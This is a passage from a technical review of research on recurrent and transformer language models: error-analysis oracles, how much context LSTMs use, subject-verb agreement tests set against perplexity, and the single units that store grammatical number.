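2. The memory oracle forgives errors in a word that has already appeared within the last 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 characters. It starts from the word's second letter, since an earlier "Mary" doesn't reveal when the name will come up again.
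3. The rare-word oracle forgives errors in words that occur at most five times in the training text, including words that never occur there.
4. The word-start oracle forgives every error straight after a space, a quotation mark or a newline.
5. The punctuation oracle forgives errors on punctuation marks.
6. The boost oracles add up to 0.5 to the probability of the correct character, which is enough to remove all the errors that are left.

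They ran the same analysis on a small LSTM with about 50,000 parameters, a twenty-sixth of the large one's 1.3 million.

| Errors removed by | Large LSTM | Share of its errors | Small LSTM | Fewer errors in the large LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram oracle | 24,989 | 18% | 61,207 | 36,218 |
| Memory oracle | 8,519 | 6% | 9,453 | 934 |
| Rare-word oracle | 11,928 | 9% | 12,360 | 432 |
| Word-start oracle | 51,957 | 37% | 53,111 | 1,154 |
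| Punctuation oracle | 8,544 | 6% | 8,728 | 184 |
| Boost oracles | 33,880 | 24% | 38,886 | 5,006 |
| All | 139,817 | 100% | 183,745 | 43,928 |

The memory errors came from words that the LSTM failed to predict even though it had already read them. In a sentence like "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", an LSTM that failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary" almost always failed on the second in nearly the same way. Karpathy and colleagues relate this to earlier work by others on dynamic evaluation, in which a network keeps training on the test text as it reads. A network that has trained on the first "Mary" predicts the second much better. The text therefore contains the necessary information, but the LSTM had not learned a general method for reusing it. Of the errors that the memory oracle removed, 40% were in words that had last appeared more than 1,000 characters earlier,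 so a short memory would fix only some of them.

Improving the LSTM's use of short context would probably remove fewer than the 18% of errors that the n-gram oracle removes. Suppose that after a certain string the three-character model gives "e" a probability of 0.6, while the eight-character model gives "a" a probability of 0.6. The oracle removes the LSTM's error whether "e" or "a" comes next, but a real model would have to choose between them before seeing which one is correct. Karpathy and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle is optimistic.

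The word-start errors, the largest group, need even more careful interpretation. After "She picked up the", many words could follow, so even a perfect model might not give any first letter a probability above 0.5. This uncertainty is part of the text's entropy. Karpathy and colleagues take the 37% as a sign that the LSTM has difficulty predicting whole words, and they suggest longer training horizons or models with a separate level for words. Some of these errors may be avoidable, but the oracle removes every error at the start of a word, whatever its cause.

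#### Why the order matters

Karpathy and colleagues warn that the order of the oracles influences the results, because one error can belong to several groups but counts only toward the first matching oracle. They tried to put the errors that are easiest to remove first.

In an invented example, a network makes 100 errors, all in people's names. Fifty are in names that are rare in the training text and have appeared recently in the novel, 30 are in names that have appeared recently but are not rare, and 20 are in names that are rare but have not appeared recently. Applying the memory oracle first removes 80 errors and leaves 20 for the rare-word oracle. Applying the rare-word oracle first removes 70 and leaves 30 for the memory oracle. The share of errors attributed to memory therefore falls from 80% to 30% when the order changes, even though the network and its errors are the same.

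The 6% for memory is a minimum, because the n-gram oracle ran first and may already have removed errors that the memory oracle would also have removed. The 18% for n-grams is not reduced in this way, since no other oracle ran before it.

#### What the threshold hides

This analysis breaks down a count of errors, although the paper's conclusion describes it as breaking down the cross-entropy loss. The two can change separately. If a larger network raises the probability of a correct letter from 0.05 to 0.45, the loss on that letter falls by 2.2 nats but the error count stays the same. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 removes an error but lowers the loss by only 0.04 nats. Karpathy and colleagues could have added up the loss in each group instead, which would have shown how much each kind of character contributes to the average loss.

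### Whether larger networks would fix the rest

The large LSTM made about 44,000 fewer errors than the small one, and n-gram errors accounted for about 36,000 of that difference. The counts in the memory, rare-word, word-start and punctuation groups barely changed. Karpathy and colleagues concluded that making the network larger had improved almost nothing except its use of the last few characters. They took this as some evidence that removing the other errors might require new architectures, and proposed letting the model attend to its recent history.

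The comparison is weaker than it looks. The n-gram oracle was applied first, so it was credited with any improvement that a short n-gram model could also have made, even at the start of a word. The large LSTM may also have become much better at repeated names without pushing many probabilities above 0.5. Both networks learned from the same 2.6 million characters, so the larger one got no additional examples of rare words. The paper suggests more training data or pretraining as a remedy for errors on those words.

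Three years later, Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, trained a 64-layer transformer to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time, using up to 512 characters of context. To test its memory, they replaced "elizabeth" in a passage with an invented name, "zjakdmu bmijwxn", so that the name appeared twice, 434 characters apart. At the second appearance, the model failed to predict the "z", but once given that letter it predicted the rest of the word correctly. It then ranked "b" second as the start of the surname and predicted all the remaining letters correctly. It could not predict the invented name when given the original passage, which lacked the earlier mention, so it must have copied the name from the context.

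The LSTM failed to do this with "Mary". But this is only one passage, and the transformer was about 180 times the size of the largest LSTM in the 2015 study and had far more training text, so the test does not separate architecture from scale. A fairer comparison is with a smaller transformer, with 12 layers and 44 million parameters, which reached 1.18 bits per character on the same Wikipedia corpus. The best recurrent networks of about that size had reached 1.27, and dynamic evaluation had lowered the figure for one of them, an LSTM variant, to 1.19. Much of the transformer's advantage over that network could therefore come from adapting to the text at hand, though the averages alone can't establish this.

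*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) offers better evidence on scale, because it compares LSTMs and transformers of many sizes trained on the same data with the same context length. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of the context but worse on later tokens, which have more text before them to draw on. This supports the 2015 proposal as far as memory is concerned, and later measurements of recall showed a similar weakness in modern recurrent models.

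Al-Rfou and colleagues report that their transformer was also least certain at the first letter of a word and became more confident with each letter after it. Attention gives a model access to earlier words, but this doesn't eliminate errors at the start of a word, where the writer could reasonably choose any of several words.

### How far back word order matters

The closing-brace test and the oracles show where an LSTM goes wrong, but they show only indirectly how much context it uses. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured this directly in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. They trained standard three-layer LSTMs to predict words on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then, without retraining, they deleted, shuffled or replaced earlier words in the test text and recorded how much the loss rose.

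When the LSTMs were given only the last 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank, or the last 250 on WikiText-2, perplexity was just 1% higher than with the full context. On average, then, they used about 200 tokens of context, and changing the network's size or dropout rate did not alter this much.

The average covers words that depend on different amounts of context. For words that appear at least 800 times in the training text, context beyond the last 50 tokens made no difference, while less frequent words benefited from more than 200 tokens of context. The LSTM relied on only the last 10 tokens to predict determiners such as "the".

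To test word order, Khandelwal and colleagues shuffled or reversed stretches of the last 300 tokens. Rearranging a window of 20 tokens raised the loss a lot if the window was the most recent one and very little if it was further back. Rearranging everything beyond the last 50 tokens left the loss unchanged. To check whether the LSTM was simply ignoring those words, they replaced them with a random sequence from the training text, and the loss rose. The network was evidently still using the identity of those distant words but not their order, which Khandelwal and colleagues describe as a rough memory of the topic.

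This seems consistent with the quotation cell, since 230 characters are only about 40 English words. But the shuffling result is an average, so it could be small even if shuffling strongly affects a small share of the words. Karpathy and colleagues found the LSTM's advantage on similarly infrequent characters, the braces and carriage returns. The result therefore shows that distant word order contributes very little to the average loss, but it doesn't show whether the LSTM ever uses that order.

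Some of the rise in loss may come from unfamiliar input, as it may when part of a trained network is switched off, because the LSTM never saw shuffled or shortened contexts in training. Khandelwal and colleagues accept this and treat the increases they measured as upper limits. They mention an LSTM by Chelba and colleagues that was trained and tested with only 13 tokens of context, and whose perplexity was about 8% higher than with unlimited context. Cutting their own LSTM's context to 13 tokens only at test time raised perplexity by 25%. The training methods differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that the test-time figure considerably overstates how much a model needs the missing words. This doesn't affect the result for distant word order, where even the upper limit is close to zero.

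Khandelwal and colleagues then examined repeated words, which were involved in the "Mary" errors. They separated words that had already appeared within the last 50 tokens from those that had appeared only further back. For the nearby group on the Penn Treebank, deleting the word's earlier appearances raised perplexity by almost 9%, and deleting all the distant context raised it by about 3.5%. For the distant group, the same deletions raised it by 2% and 12%. The LSTM could apparently copy a word it had read recently, but when a word had appeared only further back, it relied mainly on the general subject of the text.

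A neural cache stores the hidden states from earlier in the text together with the words that followed them, and raises the probability of a stored word when the current state resembles the one stored with it. Adding a cache helped most where the LSTM was weakest, on words that had appeared only in the distant context. On WikiText-2, perplexity without the cache was 53% higher for these words and 32% higher for words that had appeared nearby. The cache made predictions worse for words that had not appeared before, which made up about 20% of the words on WikiText-2 and 36% on the Penn Treebank.

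## Grammar tests that disagree with perplexity

The shuffling experiments of Khandelwal and colleagues left open whether an LSTM ever uses the order of distant words. Subject–verb agreement in English is a more direct test. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject is the plural "keys", but the singular "cabinet" is closer to the verb. A language model passes the test if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it differs in number from the subject and people sometimes mistakenly make the verb agree with it.

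### Agreement in ordinary text

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million present-tense verbs from Wikipedia, together with the words before them. They first trained a small LSTM, with 50 hidden units, directly to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and it was wrong in only 0.83% of test cases. But a second LSTM, which saw only the common nouns of each sentence, was wrong in just 4.2%, because most sentences are so simple that the nouns alone are enough to predict the verb's number.

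The two networks performed very differently on harder sentences. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full LSTM's error rate rose to about 6% and the noun-only network's to 46%. With four attractors, the full LSTM's error rate was 17.6%, while noun-only networks had error rates of up to 84%. The full LSTM must therefore have used the words between the nouns, such as "to" and "that", which indicate the sentence's structure.

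Linzen and colleagues then trained an LSTM of the same size only to predict the next word. It chose the wrong verb form in 6.78% of cases overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. To find out whether the network was too small, they also tested a language model from Google, an LSTM with about a billion parameters that was among the best of its time. The Google model was wrong on 28.5% of sentences with one attractor, compared with 32.6% for the small model. They concluded that training to predict the next word is not enough to learn agreement, and that a network needs direct training on it.

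### Agreement in nonsense

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) soon overturned this conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTMs to predict words in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, with about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and many training settings. They also wanted to rule out help from meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" over "barks" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not, without identifying the subject.

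To remove such cues, they took sentences from hand-checked corpora and replaced each content word with a random word of the same grammatical type. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The second verb must still be singular, but nothing in the meaning indicates this. In every test sentence, at least three words separated the two words that had to agree. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The LSTM figures are averages over the five networks with the lowest perplexity in each language.

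| Language | LSTM, original sentences | LSTM, nonsense | 5-gram model, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

The LSTMs evidently benefited from meaning and familiar word combinations but did fairly well without them. Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones. Since people's accuracy fell by about as much as the LSTM's, the drop may partly reflect how confusing the nonsense sentences are to read. The English figures are the least reliable because they rest on only 41 original sentences. A few of these are also ambiguous, such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" could be a noun.

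Gulordava and colleagues also tested their English LSTM on the sentences from the 2016 study. Later researchers searched this same LSTM for the units that carry grammatical number. It did far better than Google's billion-parameter model and came close to the networks trained directly on agreement, although it had only 650 units per layer, compared with 8,192 in Google's model. Gulordava and colleagues credit careful tuning, but they did not establish which differences between the models mattered. Training on Wikipedia, where the test sentences came from, may also have helped. Whatever the cause, the earlier failure of two networks did not show the limit of what an LSTM can learn from predicting words.

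### Sentence pairs built from templates

Difficult constructions are rare in real text, and real sentences differ in many ways at once, so Marvin and Linzen (2018) used templates to build about 350,000 minimal pairs for *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. They compared the probabilities of whole sentences because some rules involve more than the choice of one word. For example, "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, but the words that differ, "no" and "most", come before "ever", the word whose use they permit or rule out.

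Their LSTM had the same size and main settings as the English LSTM in the nonsense test and trained on the same Wikipedia text. They also asked people online to choose the more acceptable sentence in each pair. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of the agreement tests, with the grammatical form first in each example.

| Where the verb stands | Example | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
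| Next to its subject | The author laughs/laugh | 94 | 96 |
| In a clause after another verb | The bankers knew the officer smiles/smile | 99 | 93 |
| After a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles/smile | 57 | 85 |
| After a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile/smiles | 56 | 88 |
| After an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims/swim | 50 | 85 |
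| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love/loves swims | 84 | 78 |

A standing objection to agreement tests is that a network could pass them with a shallow rule. The LSTM's scores rule out one such rule, matching the verb to the first noun of the sentence. That rule works for "The keys to the cabinet", but it fails in the second row whenever the officer and the bankers differ in number, and the LSTM scored 99% there. Matching the verb to the nearest noun is harder to rule out. It gives the right answer in the first two rows and the last, where the LSTM did well, and the wrong answer for half of the pairs in the other rows, where the LSTM was near 50%.

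For object relative clauses, Marvin and Linzen report accuracy separately for each combination of singular and plural nouns, in the pairs whose main subject is a person and whose clause begins with "that". The last column below shows how often the LSTM preferred the singular verb, calculated from these accuracies.

| Main subject | Noun in the clause | Correct | Singular verb preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
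| Singular ("author") | Singular ("minister") | 83% | 83% |
| Singular ("author") | Plural ("ministers") | 51% | 51% |
| Plural ("authors") | Singular ("minister") | 18% | 82% |
| Plural ("authors") | Plural ("ministers") | 50% | 50% |

The LSTM preferred a singular verb about 82% of the time after a singular noun in the clause and about half the time after a plural one. Whether the main subject was singular or plural made almost no difference, although the verb should agree with it. The network was matching the verb to the wrong noun, with a general preference for singular verbs, though its 50% accuracy could look like random guessing.

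It is puzzling that such similar LSTMs did so well in the nonsense test and so badly here. Marvin and Linzen suggest that their sentences are harder than those in hand-checked corpora. Their choice of verbs may also have contributed, since accuracy ranged from 100% for "is" and "are" to 60% for "swims" even with the subject right next to the verb. A model that gives one form of a verb a higher probability, whatever the subject, gets half of a balanced set of pairs right.

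The tests with "ever" went wrong in a different way. A 5-gram model, which should score about 50% if it has learned nothing relevant, scored 6% on the simple pairs. This is probably because "Most students" is more frequent than "No students", and that difference decided which whole sentence was more probable. The LSTM's score of 40% on these pairs is therefore hard to interpret, as Marvin and Linzen acknowledge.

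### Lower perplexity with more agreement errors

Part of the case for such tests came from Tran, Bisazza and Monz's 2018 paper, *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*. They trained an LSTM and a transformer, which uses only attention, on the Wikipedia sentences from the 2016 agreement study. Both networks had four layers with 128 units. In the paper's first version, from March 2018, the transformer had the better validation perplexity, 71.39 compared with 75.17. But the LSTM predicted the right verb form more often, and its lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of attractors.

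Marvin and Linzen say the attention-only model makes three times as many errors on the difficult cases. Tran and colleagues call the LSTM's advantage across their own experiments slight but consistent. Both descriptions can be accurate when errors are rare. For example, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6% triples the number of errors but lowers accuracy by only four points.

Agreement errors barely change perplexity because the constructions that test agreement are rare. Gulordava and colleagues estimated that even in Hebrew, where their constructions are most common, the average one appears in only about 0.8% of sentences. For a rough estimate, suppose that a sentence has 25 words and that a model's loss is one nat higher on the word that must agree in every such sentence. That word is about one in 3,000, so the average loss rises by 0.0003 nats, and a perplexity of 50.00 becomes 50.02.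 By comparison, retraining the same network with a new random seed changed perplexity by about 0.4 in the experiments of Melis and colleagues.

By comparison, the gap between the two networks' perplexities corresponds to about 0.05 nats per word, roughly 160 times as much. The attention-only model must have been better at predicting many other words, which more than made up for its agreement errors. The invented table of common and rare tokens at the start of this report shows the same pattern.

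The experiment is weaker evidence for the broader claim in the paper's title, that recurrence is important for modelling hierarchical structure. The two networks were small, and a transformer with other settings might have done better. Later comparisons did not find a general advantage for LSTMs.

### Thirty-four tests on twenty models

In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) compared perplexity with grammar test scores on a larger scale. They assembled 34 sets of test sentences, or test suites, and adapted 33 of them from earlier work. The suites cover agreement, pronouns such as "himself", words such as "ever", nested clauses, and several other constructions. Most contain 20 to 30 items.

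Most suites use a 2×2 design, which is stricter than a single minimal pair. One example is the garden-path sentence "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers first take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found", where they discover that someone else kicked the child. Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten", which cannot be the main verb here, prevents the mistake, and so does adding "who was" before the verb. Combining the two changes gives four versions of the sentence.

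For each version, the researchers measure the model's surprisal at "found", $-\log_2 p$, which is its loss on that word in bits. The figures below for the two models are invented.

| Words before "found" | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A. The child kicked in the chaos | 12 | 12 |
| B. The child forgotten in the chaos | 9 | 9 |
| C. The child who was kicked in the chaos | 8 | 10 |
| D. The child who was forgotten in the chaos | 7 | 7 |

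A model passes only if it meets three conditions. "Found" must be less surprising in B than in A, and less surprising in C than in A. The difference between C and D must also be smaller than the difference between A and B, because "who was" has already removed the ambiguity and changing the verb should no longer help much. Model 1 meets all three, with a difference of 1 bit between C and D and 3 bits between A and B. Model 2 meets only the first two. Its surprisal at "found" is 3 bits lower after "forgotten" whether or not the sentence is ambiguous, which may mean only that it has learned to associate the two words. Testing only the minimal pair A and B would not have revealed this.

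The stricter conditions also make a lucky pass less likely. Random guessing scores about 25% across all the suites, compared with 50% on minimal pairs. Most of the suites are designed so that a 5-gram model cannot do better than chance, whereas a 5-gram model got the pairs with "ever" systematically wrong.

Hu and colleagues trained five kinds of model on four amounts of news text, which gives the 20 combinations. The ordered-neurons LSTM (ON-LSTM) is an LSTM with a built-in bias towards nested structure. The recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) also uses recurrent networks, but it predicts a sentence together with its parse tree, a diagram of how words group into phrases, and learns from trees that an automatic parser has produced. GPT-2 is a transformer, trained here from scratch. Their perplexities on a shared test set were:

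| Training text | LSTM | ON-LSTM | RNNG | GPT-2 | 5-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 98.19 | 71.76 | 122.46 | 529.90 | 240.21 |
| 5 million tokens | 65.52 | 54.00 | 86.72 | 183.10 | 158.60 |
| 14 million tokens | 59.05 | 56.37 | 71.12 | 37.04 | 125.58 |
| 42 million tokens | 57.09 | 56.38 | 69.57 | 32.14 | 106.09 |

The RNNG had a worse perplexity than the LSTM at every size, 69.57 compared with 57.09 on the largest corpus. But its average grammar score was higher, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The LSTM's average was below 50%, the lowest of all the neural models and less than half that of the best, a much larger GPT-2 model pretrained on 40 gigabytes of web text. The RNNG did about as well as the nonsense test's English LSTM, which was trained on 90 million tokens.

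GPT-2 was a second example. It reads pieces of words, and Hu and colleagues used its developers' list of pieces, which came from a much larger corpus. In a preliminary experiment, they trained GPT-2 on whole words instead. Its perplexity on the two larger corpora was still good, but its grammar scores fell sharply. Because the architecture stayed the same, this comparison shows that even a transformer can combine good perplexity with weak grammar.

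#### How far to trust the comparison

The RNNG's perplexity of 69.57 is an approximation. Computing the exact probability of a word would require adding up the probabilities of every parse tree that fits the sentence so far, and there are far too many. Hu and colleagues used a search that keeps only the more promising trees. This leaves out some probability, so the RNNG's true perplexity is probably somewhat lower, and the gap to the LSTM is probably smaller than reported.

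Comparing perplexities across different amounts of training text is also unsafe. Every model except GPT-2 treats a word as unknown unless it appears at least twice in the training text. With more text, these models therefore have larger vocabularies and must spread their probability over more words. This may be why the ON-LSTM's perplexity rose from 54.00 to 56.37 when it was trained on nearly three times as much text. Comparing the LSTM with the RNNG on the same corpus avoids this problem.

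The RNNG's better grammar may come from the parse trees it was trained on, which the LSTM never received, as much as from its design. The RNNG also had more parameters, 135 million compared with 88 million on the largest corpus. Hu and colleagues did little tuning, and more tuning could have changed both the perplexities and the grammar scores. Still, someone who chose between these two models by perplexity would have picked the one with the weaker grammar.

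Across all the models, architecture affected the grammar score more than the amount of training text did. The exception was agreement, where models trained on the smallest corpus did poorly. The RNNG was less sensitive than the ON-LSTM to extra phrases inserted before the critical word.

Like perplexity, a single grammar score is an average and can hide differences. *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022) compares an ON-LSTM with a plain LSTM on the template-built pairs. The ON-LSTM did better than the plain LSTM when the words that must agree were far apart, but worse when they were close together.

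### Removing a construction from the training text

A model that prefers "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" may have seen many similar phrases in training. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) used data ablation to find out how much a model depends on such examples. They made 15 versions of the English Wikipedia text from the nonsense test, each with one kind of construction removed.

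One filter removed every sentence in which a prepositional phrase modifies the subject, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". This removed 18.5% of all sentences. The remaining sentences still had such phrases after objects, so a model could learn from those and apply what it learned to subjects. The researchers used an automatic parser to find the sentences and made the filters broad, preferring to delete too much rather than leave examples behind. They then cut every version of the corpus, including the unfiltered one, to the same number of sentences to keep the comparison fair.

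They trained five LSTMs and five transformers on each of the 16 versions, for a total of 160 networks with about 68 million parameters each. They tested the networks on BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt and colleagues introduced in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and covers twelve areas of English grammar. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the training text lacked the construction being tested.

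| Removed from training | Example of a test pair | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases after subjects | A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear | −23.2 | −7.9 |
| Relative clauses after subjects | Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer/suffers | −8.3 | −8.7 |
| "Only" followed by words such as "ever" | Only/Even Bill would ever complain | −6.9 | −29.3 |
| Certain uses of "she" and "herself" | Tara thinks that she/herself sounded like Wayne | −0.1 | −0.8 |
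| Average over all targeted tests | | −5.4 | −4.6 |

Most of the changes were small, so the networks had usually learned the rule from other constructions. In the first row, however, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, while the transformer's fell from 82% to 74%. The LSTM therefore depended much more on having seen subjects of exactly this kind. The two networks' scores with the full training text were too close to show this difference.

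The transformers did better than the LSTMs on ordinary test text, with an average perplexity of 47.1 compared with 53.6. But filtering did not lower the transformers' accuracy significantly less than the LSTMs', and the transformers' accuracy on the affected tests (68.8%) was not significantly higher than the LSTMs' (66.7%). Patil and colleagues conclude that perplexity does not predict how well a model generalises from indirect evidence.

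This goes slightly beyond the evidence. With only two architectures, there are in effect only two perplexities to compare. The filters' effects also vary so much, in both directions, that a real difference between the averages could easily go undetected. Across all of BLiMP, the transformers were slightly but significantly more accurate (71.9% compared with 70.4%), as their better perplexity would suggest.

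Some of the disagreement between perplexity and grammar scores may also come from measuring the two on different text. On BLiMP's grammatical sentences, the LSTMs trained on the full text had a perplexity of 49.1 and the transformers 50.4, so the transformers' advantage must lie in other kinds of text. BLiMP's sentences are short and slightly odd, unlike most of Wikipedia.

Accuracy also changes only when a model's preference flips from one sentence to the other, so Patil and colleagues looked at the difference in log probability between the two sentences of each pair. Filtering generally made this difference smaller, even in the pronoun test. Accuracy hardly changed in that test because the networks had started with such a clear preference that they could lose much of it and still choose correctly. The LSTMs' preferences on individual pairs also stayed closer to what they had been before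 filtering than the transformers' did.

### Which verbs to test

Newman and colleagues, in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021), object that agreement tests use a few hand-picked verbs, so the score may not reflect how a model handles verbs in general. The 60% for "swims" shows that this concern is serious. They propose two measures. One tests many more verbs and counts them equally, to see whether the model applies the rule systematically. The other measures how likely the model is to inflect a verb correctly when it generates text.

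An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model assigns these probabilities:

| Verb | Plural form (correct) | Singular form (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| are/is | 0.2000 | 0.0400 |
| hang/hangs | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| rust/rusts | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

If each verb counts equally, the model gets one in three right. But when it produces one of these six words, that word is a correct plural about 83% of the time, because the model nearly always produces "are" or "is". It would score 100% on a test that used only those two words.

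Newman and colleagues found this pattern in real language models, which have trouble with agreement for unlikely verbs but still produce correct forms with high probability. For someone who wants a model to write correct English, the probability of producing a correct form is the better measure. Accuracy that includes unlikely verbs is better evidence on whether the network has learned a general rule, although a failure on "rusts" could also mean that it has barely learned the word.

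### When perplexity does predict grammar

Several of the same studies found that perplexity and grammar scores improve together. Marvin and Linzen had hoped to separate the two with their sentence pairs but did not. Their 5-gram model had a perplexity of 157.5 and mostly scored near chance. Their LSTM had a perplexity of 78.65 and scored better. An LSTM that also learned to label each word with its grammatical role had a perplexity of 61.10 and scored better still on most of the agreement tests. The 5-gram models of Hu and colleagues likewise had poor perplexities and scored at chance on grammar.

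The strongest evidence comes from the 68 LSTMs that Gulordava and colleagues trained in each language while searching for good settings. In all four languages, models with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate on agreement, with correlations from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. They take this as a sign that models naturally learn grammar as they get better at predicting words.

These results are compatible with the disagreements. The 68 LSTMs share one basic design and differ in size and training settings, so a network that learned little will tend to be bad at everything, including agreement. The clearest disagreements involve networks of different kinds, such as an LSTM and an RNNG, which may improve their predictions in different places. Even among the LSTMs, the correlations imply that perplexity accounts for about 30% of the variation in agreement accuracy in Hebrew and 61%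 in English. Perplexity can therefore help a researcher discard badly trained LSTMs, but it is a poor way to choose between two good networks when grammar matters most.

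## Switching off single units: grammatical number and sentiment

To predict "greets" after "The boy near the cars", an LSTM must keep the grammatical number of "boy" in its state while it reads the plural "cars". Grammar tests compare only the probabilities of verbs, so they can't show which part of the state holds this information. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for that part in the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on nonsense sentences. The network has two layers of 650 units, and each unit is one memory cell with its own gates. The researchers fixed the activation of each of the 1,300 units at zero, one unit at a time, and repeated the agreement tests each time.

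Removing a unit can also improve a network's decisions. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) points out that if erasing part of its representation improves some decisions, the network was relying on something misleading in those cases.

### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues generated most of their test sentences from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. In the easiest sentences, the verb comes right after its subject. Others have adverbs, a name or a second noun between the two. The researchers also used natural sentences from the Wikipedia collection of Linzen and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of correct verb forms for the intact network and for the network without each of the two units that mattered most. A dash means a drop of less than 10%.

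| Test sentences | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| Mixed sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Without unit 776, accuracy falls to about chance on plural subjects followed by a singular noun but hardly changes on singular subjects. Removing unit 988 lowers accuracy on singular subjects and hardly affects plural ones. No other unit consistently brought the harder tests down to chance, so Lakretz and colleagues call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit. They report that their key findings also held in networks trained from other random seeds. Which subjects were affected is better evidence for these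 labels than how far accuracy fell, because if zeroing a unit had simply disturbed the network, accuracy would probably have fallen on both kinds of subject.

On the mixed Wikipedia sentences, removing unit 776, the plural unit, clearly lowers accuracy, but removing unit 988, the singular unit, does not. A researcher using only this test set would have found the plural unit and probably missed the singular one. Results on the template sentences suggest part of the reason. Removing unit 776 lowers accuracy even when both nouns are plural, while removing unit 988 lowers it mainly when a singular subject comes before a plural noun. Such sentences are uncommon in ordinary text, so errors on them barely change the pooled score, just as errors on rare tokens barely change average loss.

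### How the network carries "boy" past "cars"

Lakretz and colleagues then recorded the gates and cell values of the two units, averaged over the sentences of each type. In the notation of the LSTM equations above, the singular unit processes "The boy near the cars greets" roughly as follows:

1. At "boy", the forget gate is low, which clears whatever the cell held before. The input gate opens and the proposed content $g$ is negative, so the cell takes a negative value. After a plural subject, the input gate would have stayed nearly shut.
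2. At "near", the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate has mostly closed.
3. At "cars", the input gate is shut and the forget gate is still close to 1. In the update $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t$, the first term therefore keeps the old value and the second almost vanishes, so the plural noun cannot overwrite the singular subject. The output gate also opens at this point, in time for the network to predict the verb.
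4. Once the verb has passed, the gates let the cell take a new value.

The plural unit does the same for plural subjects, and its cell value is also negative while it stores a number. The only departure from the ideal pattern is that the input gate stays slightly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "boy scouts", where the second noun determines the number.

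The stored value affects the verb through the output weights. The singular unit's weights to singular verb forms are negative, so a negative activation raises the scores of those forms. For example, if its activation were −0.8 and its weights were −0.5 to "greets" and 0.5 to "greet" (invented figures), it would add 0.4 to the score of "greets" and subtract 0.4 from the score of "greet". After the softmax, this would multiply the odds of "greets" over "greet" by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. Setting the activation to zero would remove both contributions.

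The gates need some signal of where the subject's verb is due. To find units that track sentence structure, Lakretz and colleagues fitted a regression that uses the hidden state to predict how many phrases are still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this count reaches six at "teachers" and drops to two at "are". They sampled the words so that the count did not simply grow with position in the sentence. The regression explained 85% of the variation in the count, and a small group of units had unusually large weights.

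One of these, unit 1150, has a strikingly regular pattern. Its activity rises between the subject and its verb and drops abruptly afterwards, even when a relative clause with a verb of its own comes in between. It also has strong connections to the gates of both number units. For the singular unit, leaving out the other inputs,

$$f_{988} = \sigma(\dots + w_f\, h_{1150}), \qquad i_{988} = \sigma(\dots + w_i\, h_{1150}), \qquad w_f > 0,\; w_i < 0$$

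While $h_{1150}$ is positive, it pushes the forget gate towards 1 and the input gate towards 0, so the cell holds its value. When $h_{1150}$ turns negative at the end of the dependency, both effects reverse and the cell can take in a new number. Compared with all the weights into these gates, the weights from unit 1150 to the forget gates lie 8.1 standard deviations above the mean for the plural unit and 11.2 for the singular unit, while those to the input gates lie 16.2 and 7.2 below it. The number units also inhibit each other, because each one's negative activity pushes the other's gates towards zero.

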